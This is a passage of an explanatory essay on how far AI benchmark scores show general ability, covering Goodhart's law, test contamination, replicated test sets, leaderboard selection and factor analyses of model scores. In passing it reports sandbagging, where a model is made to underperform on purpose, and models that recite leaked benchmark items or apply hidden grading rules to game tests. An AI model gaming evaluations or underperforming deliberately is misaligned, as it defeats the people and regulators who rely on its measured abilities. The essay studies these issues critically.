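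The common task method suited narrow, practical tasks because people could check whether the test resembled the job. They cannot check in the same way whether nine language tasks represent "language understanding". Raji and colleagues would expect developers to choose the tasks in a test of general ability systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they argue that in practice developers used whatever data was easily available. They conclude that even claims about general vision or language ability go further than the datasets allow. They do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, and they leave AGI aside.

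A finite test can measure a broader ability if its items are a random sample of the uses of that ability, just as a pollster can learn about a country from a random sample of a thousand people. No one has a list of every possible use of language from which to draw such a sample. Adding tasks makes a collection broader but doesn't solve this problem, so the criticism applies to MMLU as well as to GLUE.

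### A narrower range of methods

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also narrowed research. They searched about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for mentions of five approaches to AI. After 2013, work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose steeply. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows only one crop.

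They blame this partly on incentives. When publication depends on beating the best existing score, the safest project is a small improvement to the method that achieved it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper, adds that the two trends reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large neural networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to interpret that researchers had little else to judge them by. Publication counts can't show how much of the change came from benchmarks, since cheaper computing and corporate money also favoured deep learning, and it may simply have been the better method.

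Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of training examples. Two programs might both reach 95%, one after a hundred examples and the other after a million, and a leaderboard would rank them equal even though their learning curves differ greatly. As leaderboards replaced the curves, researchers lost a routine measure of how efficiently a system learns, which is central to some definitions of general intelligence.

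Koch and Peterson nevertheless concede that the monoculture may be bringing the field closer to its original goal of general AI. If so, that is because researchers concentrated on commercial tasks, not because they found a theory of the mind.

### Hardt's defence

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks: narrow goals, gaming, biased data and poor transfer to the real world. But he argues that anyone who believes progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, because the field advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. He admits that this is an observation in hindsight. It doesn't rule out that researchers would have progressed as fast, or faster, with some other system.

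Hardt finds the success puzzling because researchers broke a basic rule of statistics. They were supposed to keep the test set hidden and use it once, but they put it online and tested thousands of models on it. Hardt and Recht work out how far a model's score could then differ from its true accuracy when researchers test k models on n items. If they choose all the models in advance, the gap should be at most of the order of √(log k / n). If they design each model after seeing how earlier ones scored, the gap can reach the order of √(k / n). For 10,000 models and 50,000 yes-or-no items, ignoring constants, that is about 1.4 percentage points in the first case and 45 in the second.

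A simple example shows how the larger gap arises. A researcher writes thousands of programs that answer yes-or-no questions at random, keeps those that score above 50% on a test set, and combines them by majority vote. The combination does well on that test set but gets only about half the answers right on a new one.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set to check whether anything like this had happened. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at about the same time as the old ones. They had online workers check the labels under the original instructions, then tested models from a decade of research. With one guess per photograph, the accuracy of the best model on the old test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models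 barely changed, with the former leader coming third and AlexNet staying in 64th place.

Across all the models, the new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

Each point gained on the old photographs therefore came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than earlier models did. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test set, the later models should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most results. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, and found that they could restore the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest new photographs.

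Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to how the new photographs were matched to the old. The matching relied on how often workers agreed that a picture fitted its label, and estimates of that agreement were noisy. Correcting for the resulting bias left only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained. This makes ImageNet's absolute scores look more trustworthy than the first replication suggested. But a careful team had tried to repeat a documented procedure and still made a noticeably harder test, so a score such as 83% depends heavily on details of how people chose the pictures.

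### How far a stable ranking goes

The replication is good evidence that results on test items carry over to new items of the same kind, at least for comparing two models. A model that did better than another on the old photographs usually did better on the new ones, so its lead did not depend on those particular pictures.

Stable rankings don't show why one model is better than another. A model would gain on both test sets if it was unusually good with dogs, since the categories include 118 dog breeds, or if it recognised boats by the water around them. The rankings are compatible with either explanation, so they can't establish that the better model has more of an ability such as visual understanding. They also don't show how much of that ability any model has, because a weakness that all the models share leaves their order unchanged.

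Hardt points to ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that the ImageNet competition had identified better ways to build image classifiers. However, because each network learned the new task from new data, the experiment compared designs and did not show that any one trained network could handle both tasks.

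Rankings are less stable in other settings. *LOVM* (2023) examined models that connect images with text and found that their ranking on ImageNet did not capture how the ranking changed on other datasets. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, cites research showing that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. Even on ImageNet, the ranking became less informative near the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the test photographs using new human judgements and found that several models already matched the new labels better than the official labels did.

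Hardt says the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks used for language models, where an inference to general ability would need it most. Part of the instability comes from how results are combined. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, and a leaderboard adds up their places. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads with the lower total. If two weaker models are added that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's remains 5. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

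Language models also differ in how well their training prepares them for a test, because each developer chooses its own training data. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would measure how well models perform after that training, and a generally intelligent system should also be able to handle tasks it hasn't been prepared for.

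## How optimising for a benchmark changes what its score means

A decade of competition on ImageNet did surprisingly little damage to the test. Developers of language models have stronger reasons to chase a particular score, and more ways to raise it. High scores bring publicity and users, but they can also have legal consequences. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A developer might therefore want a low score on some tests, and can program a model to underperform, a practice known as sandbagging.

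*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the British economist Charles Goodhart's remark that patterns in data tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them to control something. People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. Exam results, for instance, are a poorer guide to what pupils know once teachers spend the year drilling past papers.

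### A small model of Goodhart's law

Suppose that a system's score is the sum of two parts,

score = A + S,

where A is the ability that the test is supposed to measure and S is skill that helps only on this test. Count both as distances from the average of the systems under comparison, so that each has a mean of zero. Assume also that A and S are normally distributed and independent of each other. The expected ability of a system with score s is then

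E[A | s] = s × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(S)),

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs from one system to the next.

Suppose Var(A) is 1. If few developers have prepared for the test, Var(S) might be 0.25, and the fraction is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. A system that scores 10 points above average is then expected to be 8 points above average in ability. If some developers start to prepare heavily, the score becomes weaker evidence of ability, even though no system has become less able. If Var(S) rises to 1, the fraction falls to 50%, and a system with the same score is expected to be only 5 points above average in ability.

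Targeting distorts the ranking less. If r is the fraction above, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems is also the more able one with probability ½ + arcsin(√r)/π. This probability falls from about 85% to 75%, so even the heavily targeted test ranks systems much better than chance.

The ranking holds up better than the formula implies if the laboratories with the most able systems also prepare best, and worse if developers of weak systems prepare hardest. The formula also covers only differences between systems, so it misses any preparation that all developers do equally. Such preparation doesn't change the ranking, but it raises everyone's score, which makes this year's systems look further ahead of older ones than they are. This may be the more serious problem for anyone using benchmarks to judge progress.

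The fraction can also fall without any extra preparation. If the leading systems become so similar that Var(A) among them drops to 0.25 while Var(S) stays at 0.25, the fraction falls to 50%. Small differences at the top of a mature leaderboard are therefore especially hard to interpret.

Whether something belongs in A or S depends on the claim. Long practice at fixing bugs in Python programs belongs in A if the claim is that a system can fix such bugs, but most of that practice belongs in S if the claim is that the system has general intelligence. A developer can increase S by letting test questions into the training data, training on tasks that closely resemble the test, submitting the best of many versions, or tuning the harness.

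### Contamination

Contamination is easiest to study in models whose inner workings are public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have completed their initial training on text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one new question from a benchmark, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark, none of which were in the input.

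Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the official solutions. One copy included the typing error "examble". The model also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. A comparable model from DeepSeek reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This correction may be too large, because a model that can recite a question might also be able to solve it, or too small, because it misses questions that a model saw in training but did not reproduce word for word. The true effect on ERNIE's average is therefore uncertain, but contamination clearly differs a great deal between developers,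 and these differences increase Var(S).

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial models, so they test indirectly for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in that data. In one test, researchers hide part of a question that cannot be inferred from the rest and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones. The models sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because some followed a guessable pattern, so only the difference between the old and new questions is evidence of contamination.

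Commercial arrangements can add to the doubt. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Nothing here shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check whether it had.

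### New copies of an old test

Another approach is to write new questions that are as similar as possible to the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced 2,108 problems without using language models. The researchers discarded those that a second person answered differently, those that failed a quality check, and those that made the answers larger than GSM8K's. They named the remaining 1,205 problems GSM1k.

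Scores could fall simply because the new problems were harder, as had happened with ImageNet, so the team tested both sets of problems on people. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, which suggests the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

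Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a new set of grade-school maths problems written to match the GSM8K benchmark, than on GSM8K itself. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, lost little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation in the gaps, so memorisation was probably not the only cause.

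The affected models could also solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap. It seems unlikely that the company had removed test questions from only its largest model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a sufficiently strong model learns to do grade-school arithmetic whether or not the test has leaked.

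GSM1k is good evidence of how well models, at least those of 2024, solve new problems of the same kind as those in GSM8K. It cannot detect whether models were trained on this style of problem, because such training would help equally on both tests.

### Altered problems

Researchers can also change the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A pupil who can work out the cost of six apples can work out the cost of seven, so accuracy should hardly change. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the altered ones, although for GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

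A second experiment added an irrelevant clause to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by as much as 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

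The first experiment has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated it on 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With just 100 original problems, a model that is right 85% of the time can score about seven points higher or lower by luck, which is enough to hide a modest drop or create the appearance of one. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. The lack of a significant drop doesn't prove that there was none, but the results with changed names and numbers are weak support for a claim about language models in general.

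Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, but *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a similar test on the same 100 problems. Stronger models largely coped with changes of wording and format, and only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the problem contained distracting material. Irrelevant details like Oliver's small kiwis therefore no longer seem to be much of an obstacle to strong models. But models still did very badly when a problem had an impossible premise and the right response was to decline to answer. Ordinary test scores rarely depend on noticing that a question makes no sense.

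For current models, the most relevant experiments involve programming. DeepSWE is a 2026 benchmark of 113 tasks, which Epoch AI says are written from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 of them, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the marking to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the modified one, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

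These large drops have several possible causes. The models may have trained on the original tasks after the benchmark came out, or practised on very similar ones, or the altered tasks may be harder. A comparison with human programmers, like the one for GSM1k, would help to rule out the last of these. Still, a system that completes two-thirds of the altered tasks is doing much more than repeating memorised solutions.

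The same researchers found more specific signs of leakage in Terminal-Bench, where systems do computer tasks by typing commands. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. It does not specify the range of each voice, but the hidden marking program checks all four ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included the four ranges. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. A comparison with the previous version is stronger evidence. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on one. In an earlier study, Kimi K3.1 kept applying such rules even after researchers had edited the task to contradict them.

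### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also raise a score without extra training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site converts the votes into ratings. It allowed some companies to test models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

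Submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best rating can pay off through luck alone, even if the versions are identical. As an experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard deviations, or 22 points, above its true rating.

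Real versions are not identical, so the developer can also choose the one whose style appeals most to Arena's users. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, received Arena ratings of 1,059 and 1,097. Versions of one model usually differ little in general ability, so choosing between them by rating selects mainly for luck and for S. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but this does not affect the argument about selection.

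According to Branford and Kraft, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This undermines the use of the scores as evidence of general ability. If one version of a model does best at mathematics and another at conversation, no single version achieved all the scores in a table of their highest results.

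### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024, after experts had removed many faulty ones. It became a standard measure of progress in software engineering, but OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the test.

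At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one accepted a solution only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", a name that a programmer would have had to guess. Other tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task described a single fault, but its tests also covered two more.

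The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Near that level, better programming can raise a model's score only a little more, but having seen the answers can still raise it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software version that had introduced it.

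To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. The audit did not measure how much this raised each model's score. Leaked answers raise scores, while the benchmark's flawed tests lower them. But OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark is more persuasive because the company had helped create it and had used it to promote its own models.

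Even with repaired tests, the score would not have been a full measure of programming. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, points out that passing an automatic marker is a different standard from passing review by a project's maintainers.

### Tuning the harness

The setup in which a model is tested can change what its coding score measures. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs whose fixes are already public. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, warns that a model with access to the internet or a project's edit history may find the known fix instead of working one out. Cursor tested models in a stricter environment that removed the history and blocked most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by one, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog.

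Looking up an existing fix is often what a good programmer would do, so it is a fault only if the score is meant to measure something else. A better harness may also reveal ability that a clumsy one had hidden. In both cases, the score may rise for reasons other than a change in the model. Epoch AI labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and reports that it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so results from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable. Changing the harness can have a very large effect, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

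### Sixty benchmarks compared

Studies of single benchmarks cannot show how common these problems are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND research report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 language-model benchmarks for features that make some last longer than others.

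For each benchmark they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by the statistical error expected in that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is

exp(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

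The "nearly half" figure depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. On a test of 10,000 questions, for example, the best model might score 90% and the fifth best 88%. Treated as a test of 100 questions, it has an R of about 0.45 and an index of 0.82, so it counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, R is about 4.5 and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five bands. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more trustworthy. The index can also be high when the leading models have similar low scores, so a high index does not always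 mean that they have mastered the test.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the features together. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference.

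The result for private tests suggests that contamination does not fully explain rising scores. If models did well only because they had seen the questions, scores should bunch near the top on public tests and stay spread out on private ones. The evidence is thin, though, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even private questions may be exposed, because researchers testing a commercial model usually have to send them to the company that runs it, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

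Two other explanations fit the finding equally well. Models may have become better at the abilities in question, which would raise scores on both public and private tests. Or developers may have trained their models intensively on that type of task, which they can do without the actual questions because a published description and a few examples reveal the format. In the model of Goodhart's law, the first explanation is a rise in A and the second is a rise in S, and hiding the questions doesn't distinguish between them.

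### Telling ability from practice

Researchers can separate test-specific gains from general ones by training a model for a particular test and seeing what else improves. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena conversations. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A developer can therefore double a score without using any test questions, through training that barely helps elsewhere. But this was a small model and a test of what users like. Training in mathematics or programming may carry over better.

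Models that score similarly on a familiar test can differ widely on a new test of the same supposed ability. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that leading models fell within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the first and zero on the second. However, DeepSWE's tasks are also longer and harder, so a weaker programmer who had never practised for either test might show the same pattern.

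A more decisive experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. It would use new tasks that require the same ability in an unfamiliar form, and test people to check that the new form is no harder, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic. If a model lost its advantage on these tasks while people did as well as before, the advantage probably came from practice at the old form. Moritz Hardt instead proposes giving every model the same training before a test, which would make S more nearly equal across models, so that the remaining differences in score would better reflect A.

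## What correlations between benchmarks say about a general ability

Even a benchmark that no developer has prepared for covers only one kind of task, so researchers have to consider many benchmarks together to argue for general ability. One way is to check whether systems that do well on one also do well on the others. Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

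### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even very different ones. He proposed that the pattern was due to a single quantity, which he called g, for "general intelligence". Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists have since found the same pattern in many sets of tests and many populations, and that g predicts education and job performance.

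A common way to extract such a general factor is principal component analysis:

1. Rescale the scores on each test so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1. The total variance of k tests is then k.
2. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variance. This weighted sum is the first component.
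3. Divide the variance of the first component by k. The result is the share of all the differences in scores that a single number per person can describe.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For three tests with correlations of 0.8, this gives 2.6 / 3, or 87%. Three uncorrelated tests still give 33%, so the percentage means little unless we know the number of tests. Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 give 55%, which is within the 40% to 60% that psychologists typically find in people.

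Some studies use a related method, factor analysis, which counts only the variation that the tests share. In the example with three tests, it gives 80% instead of 87%, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

Whichever method researchers use, the percentage of variance explained describes how systems differ, not how able they are. If three models score 5%, 10% and 15% on each of ten benchmarks, the first component explains all of the variance, even though the best model fails most of the questions. A general factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because the models don't differ in it.

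### A shared trend can produce the same figure

Newer AI models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a strong general factor. Imagine that developers improve their models at translation, chess and chemistry through three entirely separate projects. A model's score on test j is

score on test j = T + Eⱼ,

where T depends only on the release date and Eⱼ is how far the model is ahead of or behind its time on that test. Suppose that the three E's are independent of T and of one another, that T has a variance of 4 and that each E has a variance of 1. The correlation between any two tests is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the first component explains 87% of the variance, exactly as before. But among models released on the same day T doesn't vary, so the correlation is zero and the share falls to 33%. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren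 for the same reason, since both increase with age.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations. METR's time-horizon test, for instance, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can subtract the trend over time from benchmark scores and check whether models that score above the trend on one benchmark also do so on others. If they do, the shared trend can't fully explain the correlations between benchmarks. If they don't, there may be no common ability, or there may be one that rose so steadily that subtracting the trend removed it.

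### Thomson's overlapping elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could be correlated, even among people of the same age, without any single general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 800, any two tests share about 640, so the correlation between them is about 640 / 800, or 0.8. Three such tests again give a first component that explains 87% of the variance. In this model, a person's g only summarizes how strong their elements are on average.

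Thomson's explanation fits language models rather well. Nearly all their benchmarks require them to understand written English, follow instructions and answer in the expected form. Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping internet text, which could also make their scores rise together.

If Spearman was right, an improvement in the common ability should help with any new task that requires it. Thomson's explanation implies that the benefit depends on how many elements the new task shares with the old ones. Scores on a hundred written tests could then show a strong general factor, and a system that did well on them could still be very bad at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. But even if Thomson was right, a system that had mastered nearly all the elements could do nearly everything, which is general intelligence by some definitions.

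### What studies of language models found

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. It concluded that a single factor does not explain the models' abilities. With so few language models, however, the factor model fitted the data less well than social scientists normally require.

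David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac expected the benchmarks to fall into the groups that psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but those groups did not fit the data acceptably.

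Ilić and Gignac interpreted the general factor as a sign of achievement rather than intelligence. A pupil who has studied hard may do well in every exam, which shows how much the pupil has learned but not how well they would handle an unfamiliar problem. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems for which earlier learning is of little use. François Chollet draws a similar distinction when he defines intelligence as efficient learning. Correlations can't settle which interpretation is right, because either achievement or intelligence could make scores rise together.

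Later work has usually found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The researchers saw this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many seemed to measure the same thing.

Kearns suspects that this common factor is largely model size. On 19 groups of difficult language puzzles, the average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains. Removing the effect of size also has the same problem as subtracting a trend, because developers make models larger partly to increase their general ability.

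Another of Kearns's results shows that the count of factors can depend on how scores are scaled. On the raw scores, the strongest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. Kearns then stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. After that, the strongest factor accounted for 41% and the next for 36% or 37%, whether or not the statistical model included size. Changing the scale seems to have split the dominant factor, and no scale is obviously correct for benchmark scores.

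Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose very consistently with model size, while some of the separate factors hardly changed. For example, the factor specific to a test of following instructions depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the models after their initial training. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, only one model from the original leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%. A leaderboard's average may therefore be a fair guide to which models are broadly strong, but a poor guide to which one is the most generally able.

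### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer tracked the factor over time, using published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Most models had missing scores, and only 19 had results for all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. For these 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

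When Krakauer subtracted the trend in release dates, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. They averaged 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, which is what the formula gives for five tests with that average correlation. So models that did unusually well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest. A shared trend doesn't explain this, but a shared recipe or overlapping elements might.

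Krakauer then divided the models by period and used four of the five benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. The last group includes OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to work through problems at length. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, after a period when they had all simply built larger models.

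The 64% figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few for a statistical test. For the larger groups, he compared the real data with 10,000 versions in which he randomly shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models. In each of these groups, the first component was much stronger than in the shuffled data, but the second was not.

Saturation could also have caused the decline. Once the leading models all score between 94% and 97% on school arithmetic, their order on that test depends largely on luck, and its correlation with other tests falls. The general factor would then look weaker even if the models' abilities were as closely linked as before.

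Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs has a similar problem. After he removed the general factor, most of the correlations between benchmarks became negative, and he concluded that models gain in one area partly at the expense of another. But removing the factor makes negative correlations almost inevitable. Once we subtract a model's overall level, a score above that level on one test has to be balanced by scores below it on others. For k equally correlated tests with no trade-offs, the average correlation after this subtraction is −1 / (k − 1). That is −0.25 for five tests, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

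In Krakauer's remaining correlations, competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. These two pairs were also the most closely correlated when he subtracted only the trend. There may well be some specialisation beneath the general factor, but 19 models are too few to describe it with confidence.

A weaker general factor wouldn't mean that AI had moved away from general intelligence. If every model improved on every benchmark, but some improved faster at mathematics and others at programming, the first component would explain less of the variance.

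### The trouble with labels such as "reasoning"

Benchmarks are usually labeled with the name of an ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these names correspond to real differences. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Their main analysis used 48 of these, leaving out four on which the models' scores were too similar and four on which the answer format had distorted the results.

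If "reasoning" benchmarks measure something distinct from knowledge, they should rank models more like other reasoning benchmarks do than like knowledge benchmarks do. Desai and colleagues found that rankings often agreed just as closely between benchmarks with different capability labels as between those with the same label. Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the others by this measure.

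They also predicted whether an AI model would answer individual questions correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, one statistical model gave the AI model a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. When the pair was a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so these were, if anything, slightly less alike than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark.

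The method can detect a large difference between abilities. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, presumably because a very cautious model refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

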